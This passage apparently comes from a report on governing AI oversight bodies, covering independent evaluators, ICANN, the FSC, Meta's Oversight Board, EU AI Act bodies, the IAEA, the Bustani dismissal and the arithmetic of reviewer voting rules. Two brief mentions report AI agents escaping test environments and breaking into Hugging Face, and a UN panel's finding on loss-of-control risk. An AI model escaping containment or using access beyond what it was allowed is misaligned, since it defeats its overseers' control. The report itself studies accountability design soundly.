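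| Illinois law | The developer | The developer | Nobody named | The developer, since the law sets no limit |
| White House accord | The company | The company | Nobody outside the company | The company |

Illinois and the accord both look more like Gujarat's old system than its new one. A conscientious company can do more than either requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. METR will publish its results. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement, and the other five companies are free to make different arrangements.

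Some commercial auditors want rules too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by another auditor, argues that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting good ones. Both authors' firms sell audits, so they would benefit from rules that exclude cheaper rivals. Gujarat's prices nevertheless suggest that undercutting is a real danger. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than the public.

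The task force, whose 120 days end on about 12 February 2027, has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability", according to Gold. The task force could ask the six companies to pay into a common fund and accept an evaluator drawn from an approved list. A second evaluator could repeat one test in five without warning. The companies could agree to this without a new law, but a company that disliked its evaluator could withdraw until Congress made the system compulsory.

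## Boards shared among industry, government and civil society

A multi-stakeholder board is one body that could write the standards auditors apply. It is a governing or advisory board on which groups such as industry, government, researchers and civil society share the seats. Such a board usually lets a public interest group help write the rules, whereas tripartism lets it help enforce them.

### Three claims

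Supporters say these boards bring in knowledge the government lacks, represent the people a decision affects, and stop any one group from ruling. A board can do one of these and fail at the others. Twelve professors of machine learning would know how to test a model, but they would not represent the call-centre workers it might replace. If six trade unionists joined them, the workers would be represented, but a minister could still ignore the board if it only gave advice. A board split evenly between AI developers and their largest customers would stop either side from dominating but leave out everyone else.

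Whoever defines the groups represented on a board decides much of the outcome. If developers, cloud companies and business users each count as a group, business gets three shares of the seats instead of one. It also matters who picks the members, because a group that picks its own can replace someone who stops speaking for it, while a government that picks them can leave out its critics.

A board's voting rules matter as much as how its seats are divided. Suppose industry, government and civil society have four seats each. If seven of the 12 votes are enough to pass a decision, any two groups can overrule the third. If a decision needs a majority within each group, no group can be outvoted, but two of the four industry members can block any rule, which suits developers who want no rule at all.

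### ICANN

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit, coordinates the internet's domain names. It decides, for instance, who may run a new domain ending such as .africa. The US government supervised its core technical work until October 2016, then left that supervision to ICANN's own community.

A nominating committee picks eight of the 16 voting directors. The groups responsible for internet addresses, country domains and generic domains each pick two, and a committee for ordinary internet users picks one. The chief executive has the last seat. Governments can only advise the board, but it needs 60 per cent of its votes to reject advice that no government opposed.

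Since 2016, five of ICANN's constituent groups, including the governments' committee, have been able to remove directors. Three of the five must agree to remove a director the nominating committee chose, and four must agree to dismiss the whole board. In either case, no more than one group may object. By 2025 the groups had not removed anyone. This may be because the threat of removal restrains directors, or because such different groups rarely agree to take so drastic a step.

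ICANN's independent review process lets people or companies harmed by a board decision ask outside arbitrators whether the decision violated ICANN's bylaws. In 2010 a panel sided with a company that wanted to run .xxx for pornography, and the board approved the domain the next year, although the ruling was only advisory. In 2015 another panel found that the board had wrongly accepted governments' objections to one applicant for .africa without investigating them, but that applicant never got the domain.

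Rulings by ICANN's review panels became binding in 2016, but they can take years. In 2019 ICANN dropped its price limits on .org addresses, although almost all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed this. Namecheap, which sells domain names, asked for a review in February 2020. In December 2022 the panel ruled that ICANN had violated its bylaws but did not restore the limits. A similar process for AI would have to be far quicker to affect the release of a model.

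### The Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, sets standards for responsible forestry, and wood from forests that meet them can carry its label. Its members belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber. Each chamber has a third of the vote, split equally between members from richer and poorer countries, so the industry does not gain voting weight when more timber companies join. A motion needs a majority in every chamber to pass.

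The FSC's members have argued about how its chambers are set up. Business had a quarter of the vote until 1996, when its share rose to a third. Indigenous peoples have no chamber of their own and vote mostly in the social one, though they have had an advisory committee since 2013.

Equal chambers can produce compromises, but slowly. The FSC used to refuse its label to most plantations on land cleared of natural forest after November 1994. Companies with newer plantations wanted to join, while environmentalists feared rewarding deforestation. In 2017 members called for a new policy, and in 2022 they moved the cut-off date to the end of 2020, provided that companies repair some of the earlier damage. By then Greenpeace International, a founding member, had left, complaining that the FSC did not protect forests consistently.

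Studies of the label's effect have had mixed results. Allen Blackman and two colleagues (2018) found that certification had no significant effect on deforestation in Mexico. Joeri Zwerts and colleagues (2024) used camera traps in Gabon and the Republic of Congo and recorded more large mammals in certified logging areas than in uncertified ones. Neither study can show what the three chambers contributed. The chambers control only the rules, while forestry companies choose and pay the auditors who apply them. The same arrangement produced many false reports in Gujarat.

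### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta chose the first four co-chairs, then worked with them to choose the other early members. The members are mostly academics, journalists and former officials, who bring knowledge but do not represent any group.

A trust funds Meta's Oversight Board, with $130 million that the company provided in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a ruling. Meta cannot take the money back, but it can decline to give more.

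Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains that Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations. In 2023 the Board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

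By the end of 2021 the Oversight Board had received more than a million appeals and decided 20 cases, 14 of them against the company. More recent cases involve AI. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* includes an order to remove a deepfake video of a British local politician.

Compliance with the recommendations is harder to judge. According to Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* grouped together the recommendations Meta had carried out, those in progress and those Meta said it was already following, which made up 74 per cent of the 317 the Board had made by then. The Board itself therefore caused fewer changes than the figure suggests.

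In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech. Meta's Oversight Board could not stop these changes. It responded in April with 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). A board with the same powers at an AI developer could overturn a single user's ban but would have no say over whether the company released a dangerous model.

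### The EU's forum and panel

The EU AI Act has separate bodies for representation (the Advisory Forum) and expertise (the Scientific Panel). The Commission appointed members to both on 1 June 2026, more than eight months after applications closed.

The Commission selected the Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants, and they serve two-year terms. *The Advisory Forum* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the law requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and between small and large companies. Two EU agencies and three standards organisations have permanent seats. The Forum gives opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, which represents national governments. The Commission must also consult the Forum when requesting technical standards.

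The nonprofit law centre ECNL, which has an expert on the Forum, objects that only 36 members represent registered non-profits. Its *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) treats this as evidence that public interest groups have only a fifth of the seats. The count is only a rough guide to public interest representation, because universities can also be non-commercial and a trade association can be a registered non-profit.

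The delay in setting up the Forum did clearer damage, because the Forum did not yet exist when the Commission was working on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk AI in the first half of the year. In April more than 35 organisations and researchers complained to the AI Office about the delay in an open letter from ECNL (2026).

In November the AI Act Advisory Forum elected one co-chair from a software company and one from a digital rights group, adopted its rules of procedure and discussed AI companions and agents. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports no formal opinion from the Forum.

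The Scientific Panel has 60 experts, most of them academics, who serve as individuals. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars them from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, and it requires their declarations of interest to be public. The regulation does not mention contracts between a provider and an expert's employer. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for OpenAI. Ties like this make the public declarations important. The Commission also decides whether to renew each expert's two-year term, which gives experts a reason to avoid displeasing it.

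The panel's main power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the Act's strictest rules. At least 31 of the 60 experts must vote for it. After receiving a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to close it or act on it, for example by demanding documents or testing the model. An alert can also lead the Commission to place a model under the strictest rules. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, expect developers to contest such decisions if their models fall below the Act's computing threshold.

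The panel can also ask the AI Office to obtain information from a developer if 20 experts agree. The office must give reasons if it refuses, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons when it closes an alert. Experts are paid only for tasks the office requests, so an alert they write on their own initiative is unpaid. Paying for that work and requiring a written reply to each alert would cost little and make the power to issue alerts easier to use.

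After a special meeting on 9 October, the panel supplied questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* shows that the panel was still working out its first projects in late November, and mentions no alert.

### People nobody elected

Critics of multi-stakeholder boards object that groups with the money for staff and travel win the seats, then speak for millions of people who never chose them. A campaign group in Brussels may answer more to its donors than to the public. ICANN tried to fix this in 2000 by letting internet users around the world elect five directors. Only about 34,000 of the several hundred million people online voted, and ICANN gave up direct elections two years later.

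Another option is a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery. Organisers invite people at random, then draw a group from those who accept to match the population in age, sex, education and region. The members hear from experts, discuss the question for several days and vote on recommendations. Companies cannot build relationships with the members in advance, because nobody knows who they will be. But people who accept an invitation may differ from those who ignore it, and the organisers still choose the question and the experts.

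Belgium held an assembly on AI in early 2024, while it chaired meetings of EU ministers. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends and recommended how the EU should handle AI. Their recommendations were not binding and came too late to change the main content of the AI Act, which EU negotiators had settled the previous December.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans online to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic trained a model on the results, and it showed less social bias in tests than a model trained on the company's own rules. In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models. However, the participants never met to discuss the rules, and the company decided which rules to keep.

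Citizens' assemblies have had more influence where an elected body had to respond. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion. A parliamentary committee considered its report, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that being chosen by lottery does not give members of a citizens' assembly authority over everyone else. They resemble the public at first, but after weeks of study their views may differ from the public's, and nobody can vote them out. This is a good reason not to let an assembly block an AI model, but a weaker reason not to ask its advice. An assembly could consider, for example, how long testers may hold back a useful model. The legislature would still set the limit, and a law could require it to explain publicly any decision to reject the assembly's advice.

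## International AI bodies and who can hold them to account

An international AI body has no legislature above it to set its limits. Governments create it by treaty or informal agreement, and ordinary people can influence it only through those governments. An American voter elects a president, who picks an ambassador, who votes on a board with other countries' ambassadors. The board appoints a director, who hires an inspector to examine a model. A voter who objects to the inspector's work has to go through every one of those steps, and most of the governments on the board answer to other countries' voters or to no voters at all.

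Most international organisations have legal immunity, which prevents national courts from hearing cases against them. Without it, the country that hosts an organisation could use its courts to pressure the staff. But immunity may also leave people harmed by the organisation with no court to go to.

### To whom these bodies answer

In a democracy, the voters who give officials their power also live with the results. In international bodies, these are often different people. Grant and Keohane (2005) point out in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* that the World Bank cannot easily answer both to the US Treasury, which helps to fund it, and to the poor people its projects affect. It is also unclear who counts as affected. If being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could claim a say in the decisions of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. International AI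 bodies face the same problem, because a widely used AI model affects almost everyone.

Grant and Keohane list seven ways of holding power to account in world politics.

| Mechanism | Who applies it | What the organisation or official can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | Promotion or a job |
| Supervisory | Member states | Powers or office |
| Fiscal | Funders | Money |
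| Legal | Courts and tribunals | Authority or, for individuals, liberty |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Capital or sales |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Cooperation |
| Public reputational | Other organisations and the public | Prestige |

They conclude that international organisations are more accountable than critics suppose, but mainly to the powerful states that supervise and fund them. Informal networks of officials from different governments face much weaker constraints. The only checks that the most powerful states consistently face are criticism from other governments and damage to their reputation.

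Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask when such a body has a right to rule. They reject the consent of states as a sufficient test, because many governments do not represent their own people and democratic ones tend to disregard foreigners. They also reject global democracy as a requirement, since it is not feasible. Their own standard has three parts:

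1. Democratic states must continue to consent to the body.
2. It should not persist in serious injustices, should provide benefits that no feasible alternative clearly exceeds, and should follow its own procedures and goals.
3. It must give outsiders reliable information, justify its controversial decisions in public, and let people challenge whom it answers to and by what standards.

The third part matters because outsiders often cannot check the second. Buchanan and Keohane compare an organisation that withholds information to a car dealer who won't let a mechanic look at the car. They presume in favour of openness but allow exceptions, so an AI body could still keep dangerous test details secret. It would have a much weaker case for hiding its votes or its reasons.

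### How the IAEA divides power

The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI agency, divides power among a Board of Governors, a General Conference and a Director General. Under the Statute of the IAEA, every member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. The Conference elects 22 of the 35 governors and can send the budget back to the Board. The outgoing Board chooses the other 13 from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would in practice give the United States and China permanent seats.

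Changing these rules is hard. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an amendment to enlarge the Board to 43 seats, but two-thirds of them must ratify it, and it was still not in force 25 years later.

The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the Conference's approval, and the Director General works under the Board's control. The Statute forbids staff to take instructions from governments and forbids governments to try to influence them. It has no procedure for dismissing the Director General. It also makes the agency responsible for both promoting nuclear energy and checking that nobody diverts it to weapons. Congress ended a similar combination of roles at the Atomic Energy Commission.

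If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the Director General, who must pass it to the Board. The Board reports the violation to the UN Security Council and tells the state to correct it. The Board can cut off the agency's assistance, and the Conference can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights, but only the Security Council can order every country to impose sanctions. The Council did so against Iran in 2006. When the Board reported Syria in 2011 for building a secret reactor, the Council took no action because Russia and China opposed it.

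These checks constrain some states much more than others. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto sanctions against itself or an ally. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty allows only these five countries to have nuclear weapons, and they choose which of their civilian sites the inspectors may visit.

A recent appointment shows how much discretion the Director General has. In November 2026 Rafael Grossi chose Alexey Ferapontov, the deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator, to run the IAEA's nuclear energy department. Ukraine had sanctioned Ferapontov over Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The 35 governors received a note and the offer of an informal briefing, but Grossi made the decision, according to ABC News' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* (2026). He stood by it after both Ukraine and the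 EU objected, as Digges (2026) reports in *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry*.

Grossi is also running for UN secretary-general, and Russia could veto the candidacy. Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026) cites analysts who think Russia and China are unlikely to support it. Grossi says the choice of Ferapontov was based on technical ability, and the timing does not prove otherwise. But the head of an agency that inspects states should not need their votes for another job. An AI treaty could bar the director, for a few years after leaving office, from seeking any post that depends on governments' votes.

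### The dismissal of José Bustani

In 2002 the United States had José Bustani removed as head of an international inspection agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was its first Director-General, and its member states had unanimously given him a second four-year term in 2000. In March 2002 the United States asked the Executive Council for a vote of no confidence. Seventeen members supported the motion, five opposed it and 18 abstained, well short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

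The United States then called a special session of all member states. On 22 April they dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. American officials complained of poor financial management and low staff morale. Bustani later said the real reason was an effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have let inspectors in and weakened the case for war.

Bustani took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for dozens of international organisations. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, because the dismissal was a political decision and the Director-General was not a member of staff. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232* in July 2003, holding that ending an official's contract early is an administrative decision even when the motives are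 political.

The judges found the stated reason, a "lack of confidence", extremely vague. They held that member states may not dismiss the head of an organisation at their "unfettered discretion", because that would expose officials to political pressure. Dismissal might be lawful for grave misconduct, but only after an independent and impartial body had heard the case. *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT*, a legal case note, points out that the head of an organisation is both an employee and an office-holder. The tribunal could protect Bustani because it treated the case as an employment dispute.

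The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani salary for the rest of the term and €50,000 in moral damages. Bustani had not asked for the job back, and a successor had been in place for a year. The OPCW had to pay, so all its members shared the cost, not just the government that had led the campaign. A share of that award is very little money for a large state that wants a new director. An AI treaty would protect its director better if it listed the grounds for dismissal and required a hearing before the director left office.

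### People whom an international body harms

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets, as the UN Charter required. Kadi saw no evidence, had no hearing, and had no contract to sue over. The committee decided by consensus, so any one of its 15 members could keep a person on the list.

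In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the asset freeze as it applied to Kadi, because the EU had not disclosed the evidence against him and no court could review it. The judges said they were reviewing the EU's own regulation, not the Security Council's decision. In practice, European governments had to choose between obeying their court and obeying the Security Council.

The Security Council created an Ombudsperson for the list in 2009, probably largely because of such cases. Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing someone, the name comes off after 60 days unless the whole committee votes to keep it or a member refers the case to the Council. One hostile government can therefore no longer block a removal within the committee. Kadi came off the list in 2012. But the Ombudsperson sees secret evidence only if governments share it, and covers only one of the UN's many sanctions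 lists. One Ombudsperson resigned in 2021, complaining that the office lacked institutional independence.

The World Bank set up its Inspection Panel in 1993, after protests over a dam in India that displaced many thousands of people. Any two people who believe a Bank project has harmed them can complain. If the Bank's board approves an investigation, the panel's three members check whether the Bank followed its own policies. They serve one five-year term and can never work for the Bank again, so they have no career there to protect. The panel's first case concerned a planned dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project in 1995. But the panel cannot order compensation, stop a loan, or object when the Bank correctly follows a bad policy.

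The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, has a separate complaints office. The IFC lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat. Fishermen and farmers complained that the plant had damaged their fishing grounds and water, and in 2013 the office found that the IFC had not properly supervised the project. The IFC largely rejected the findings, so the villagers sued the IFC in Washington.

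In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled 7–1 that American law gives international organisations only as much immunity as foreign governments have, which does not cover many commercial activities. The Indian villagers who had sued the IFC still lost in 2021, when the D.C. Circuit held that it remained immune because the case was essentially about conduct in India. The Supreme Court's ruling also does not help people harmed by organisations with broader immunity under a treaty. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, American courts dismissed the victims' claims because a treaty gives the UN full immunity.

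An AI agency could cause comparable harm by leaking a company's model or by wrongly declaring it dangerous. Its founders could keep the agency's general immunity but let a standing panel of arbitrators award damages for a short list of wrongs. The agency would need a reserve fund to pay those damages, because governments might otherwise prefer not to compensate victims.

### Votes and power

States that host the leading developers will probably want more votes than other states. But a state's share of the votes can differ greatly from its power to change the outcome. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this power by counting the groups of members in which a state is decisive, meaning that the group has enough votes to pass a decision with that state but not without it.

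Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, have 45, 25, 20 and 10 votes. The table shows which states are decisive if a decision needs 51 or 67 votes.

| Group | Votes | Decisive if 51 are needed | Decisive if 67 are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B | A, B |
| A, C | 65 | A, C | Group loses |
| A, D | 55 | A, D | Group loses |
| B, C, D | 55 | B, C, D | Group loses |
| A, B, C | 90 | A | A, B |
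| A, B, D | 80 | A | A, B |
| A, C, D | 75 | A | A, C, D |
| All four | 100 | Nobody | A |
| **Times decisive** | | **A 6, B 2, C 2, D 2** | **A 5, B 3, C 1, D 1** |

With a quota of 51, A has 6/12 of the power, or 50 per cent, and the others have 16.7 per cent each. D has as much power as B with less than half as many votes. With a quota of 67, the shares are 50, 30, 10 and 10 per cent. A's share is the same, but A now has a veto, because B, C and D can no longer pass a decision without it. Decisions are also harder to pass, since only five groups can win instead of eight.

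The high quota here gives the largest state a veto and takes power from the two smallest, even though smaller states often ask for a high quota to protect themselves from the largest. The United States has a similar veto at the International Monetary Fund because it holds about 16.5 per cent of the votes and the biggest decisions need 85 per cent.

If the leading state in an AI body held 55 of 100 votes and the quota was 51, it would have all the power, and its partners would only be advisers. A quota of 67 would force it to find at least one partner, but it could still block any finding against its own developers. The founders could avoid this by using different rules for different decisions. For example, they could let a simple majority of states open an inspection, with no vote for the state that hosts the developer, and use weighted votes only for the budget. The voting power index treats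 every group of states as equally likely, which is unrealistic if some partners always vote with the leading state.

### Existing and proposed AI bodies

Two of the four arrangements below already exist for AI. The other two are older organisations that people have proposed as models.

| Body | Who appoints its leaders or members | Who can dismiss them | Who can appeal | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
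| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, on the secretary-general's recommendation | The Assembly can replace them after three years | Nobody, but its findings do not bind anyone | States do not join it, but can ignore it |
| Network of AI institutes | Each government, for its own institute | Each government, for its own institute | Nobody | Any government, at any time |
| IAEA | The Board, with the Conference's approval | The Statute does not say | States, to the International Court of Justice | Any state, by written notice |
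| Intelsat, from 1973 | Its board, with the member states' approval | Its board, for cause | Members, to arbitrators | Any member |

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments were to meet in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot make rules.

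In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that stopping that incident was no guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents. Publishing such findings holds companies accountable through their reputations, and the panel did so within months of the incident. Unlike the EU's AI Office, however, it cannot compel a company to hand over documents.

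Governments' role in choosing the experts gives the panel political standing but could threaten its independence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for developing countries, argues that scientific panels lose authority if they fail to balance political standing with independence. The panel's members need the Assembly's approval to serve again, so they may feel pressure to please governments. Limiting members to a single term would remove that pressure, but the panel would lose experienced people.

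Government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU formed a network in November 2024. They have tested models together and compared methods, and in late 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name. The network is an example of the informal cooperation that Grant and Keohane consider least accountable. Voters can hold only their own government's institute to account, and a developer or researcher who thinks a joint test was wrong has nobody to complain to.

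This matters little while the network only compares methods, but it would matter much more if governments began to block models based on joint tests. The members could then agree, without a treaty, to publish any dissent and answer written objections.

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The agency would inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict their release. The IAEA's record suggests that inspection could work, at least against states without a veto on the UN Security Council. But the United States and China, which host most frontier developers, both have a veto. If the agency had to refer violations to the Council, enforcement would fail in the most important cases, because each country could veto action against itself.

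In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way to enforce AI standards without a Security Council vote. An international agency would inspect how governments regulate AI and certify those that met a minimum standard. Certified countries would then refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling them chips. But a ban on American AI might hurt the countries imposing it more than the United States, and an AI company could lose its markets because of its government's failings. The scheme would therefore need an appeals process open to companies as well as states.

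A state can also leave. In June 1994 the IAEA's Board cut most assistance to North Korea, which withdrew from the agency three days later. North Korea left the non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A long notice period would give other governments more time to respond, but could not force a determined state to stay.

**A consortium like Intelsat.** Intelsat was an intergovernmental organisation that built and ran the first global system of communications satellites. In 2025 the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar proposed it as a model for a US-led international project to develop advanced AI. Intelsat's founders began with an interim agreement in 1964, under which the United States held about 61 per cent of the votes. Once other countries had a stake, the United States accepted the permanent agreement of 1973, which tied votes to each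 member's use of the system and capped any one member at 40 per cent.

That is an encouraging precedent for partners in an AI project, but countries outside the project would have no vote. The consortium would also build the models whose safety it had to judge, so it would need a separate body to test them. Withdrawals would also be more dangerous than they were for Intelsat. A country that left Intelsat could take back its money but not the satellites, while a country that left an AI project could keep copies of the models and everything its engineers had learned.

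## Dividing authority among states and countries

Governments that cannot agree on an international agency can still each oversee AI under their own laws. What they achieve depends on how their powers combine. Under divided authority, each body has its own subject. For example, a health regulator checks medical AI and a banking regulator checks AI that approves loans. Under overlapping authority, several bodies may act on the same subject without waiting for each other. Under veto authority, all the bodies must agree before anything goes ahead. Overlapping powers to block a model work as a veto, because the developer needs every body to allow it.

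### Three reviewers

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that administrators were wrong to treat all duplication as waste. A car with two separate brake circuits can still stop if one fails, and two agencies watching for the same danger can catch each other's mistakes. Each backup sharply lowers the chance of total failure, as long as the parts fail independently.

In 1986, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analyzed the drawback of this protection by comparing a hierarchy, in which a project needs every reviewer's approval, with a "polyarchy", in which one approval is enough. The hierarchy rejects more good projects, and the polyarchy accepts more bad ones. The better choice depends on how common bad projects are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

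Suppose three reviewers examine every AI model. Each misses a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time and wrongly blocks a safe one 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If any reviewer can block a release, a dangerous model gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). But a safe model also needs all three to clear it, so the reviewers wrongly block 27.1 per cent of safe models (1 − 0.9³).

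If blocking a model takes two votes out of three, a dangerous model gets through when at least two reviewers miss it. The chance of this is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4 per cent. The same formula gives a 2.8 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a safe model.

| Votes needed to block | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 27.1% |
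| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.1% |

The two-of-three rule releases fewer dangerous models and blocks fewer safe ones than a single reviewer does. If 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, the one-vote rule releases 0.4 of them on average and blocks 257 safe models, while the two-of-three rule releases 5.2 and blocks 27. The one-vote rule is therefore better only if a dangerous release does more harm than about 48 wrongful blocks. That is plausible for a model that could help start an epidemic, but not for one that makes spam cheaper.

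Shared tests remove much of the benefit. Suppose that in half of all cases the three reviewers rely on the same laboratory's result, so they are all right or all wrong. Each reviewer is as accurate as before, but the one-vote rule now misses 10.4 per cent of dangerous models instead of 0.8 per cent, and the two-vote rule misses 15.2 per cent.

Pressure shared by all reviewers pushes their errors in the same direction. If a campaign for leniency makes each reviewer miss half of the dangerous models, the one-vote rule misses 12.5 per cent of them and the two-vote rule misses 50 per cent. If only one reviewer gives in and approves everything, those rules miss 4 and 36 per cent. An extra reviewer therefore helps most when it runs its own tests and answers to different politicians.

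### What the states add

American states answer to different politicians, since the president cannot dismiss a governor or a state attorney general. They do less well on independent testing, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois rely heavily on documents that developers write themselves. California's law centres on a public safety plan in which a large developer explains how it finds and reduces the risk of a disaster causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. If a developer has misjudged its own model, all three states can receive the same mistaken assessment.

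The table compares the three laws with the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes most of the differences.

| | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
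| Illinois | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Federal draft | 15 days | Every six months | $1 million per violation per day |

None of the three states reviews models before release, so the error calculation does not apply to them directly. They provide a second place to send reports and a second set of prosecutors. If the White House lost interest in AI incidents, developers would still have to report them to the states.

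Volkswagen's diesel fraud shows that a state with its own laboratory can help expose wrongdoing. In 2014 university researchers found that some of the company's cars polluted far more on the road than in official tests. Volkswagen recalled the cars, but California's air regulator tested them again and found little improvement. California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then jointly pressed the company, which admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat on the tests. Germany's vehicle authority had not caught the fraud. No state yet has comparable facilities for testing AI.

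States can also try out rules before Congress adopts them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. The resulting laws are easier to comply with, but the states have therefore tested only a narrow range of ideas.

### The case for one national rule

A developer normally trains one model for the whole country. If California, home to about one in nine Americans, requires a change to the model itself, people in Texas get the changed model too, although they cannot vote in California. The Supreme Court does not strike down state laws because of such spillovers. In 2023 it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Only Congress can reliably settle whose preferences should apply nationwide.

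*America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Bloomberg Government article by the Republican and the Democrat sponsoring the Great American AI Act, points out that the dangers also cross borders. Weak regulation in one state can expose its neighbours to an attack, and a state with strict rules bears the burden of safety that benefits everyone. The federal government also has the classified intelligence needed to judge some threats, and it negotiates with China. A state official without that intelligence or a role in those negotiations could demand the wrong safeguard or publish a detail that helps an attacker.

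The number of states is another argument against state control. If all 50 could block a model, and each independently blocked 1 per cent of safe ones by mistake, 39.5 per cent of safe models (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would be blocked in at least one state. Even if states could not block models, complying with 50 sets of definitions and forms would cost a small developer proportionately more than a large one. With a national rule, voters would also know which government had written it if it failed.

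These are good reasons to keep states from licensing models or dictating how developers train them, but weaker reasons to cancel three similar reporting laws, since a developer can meet the different deadlines by reporting within 72 hours everywhere. They also depend on the national rule existing and somebody enforcing it.

### Attempts to displace state law

Congress has repeatedly considered preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. An attempt to preempt state law through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

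President Trump then acted alone. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order. New York's governor signed the state's AI law later that month, and Illinois followed in July.

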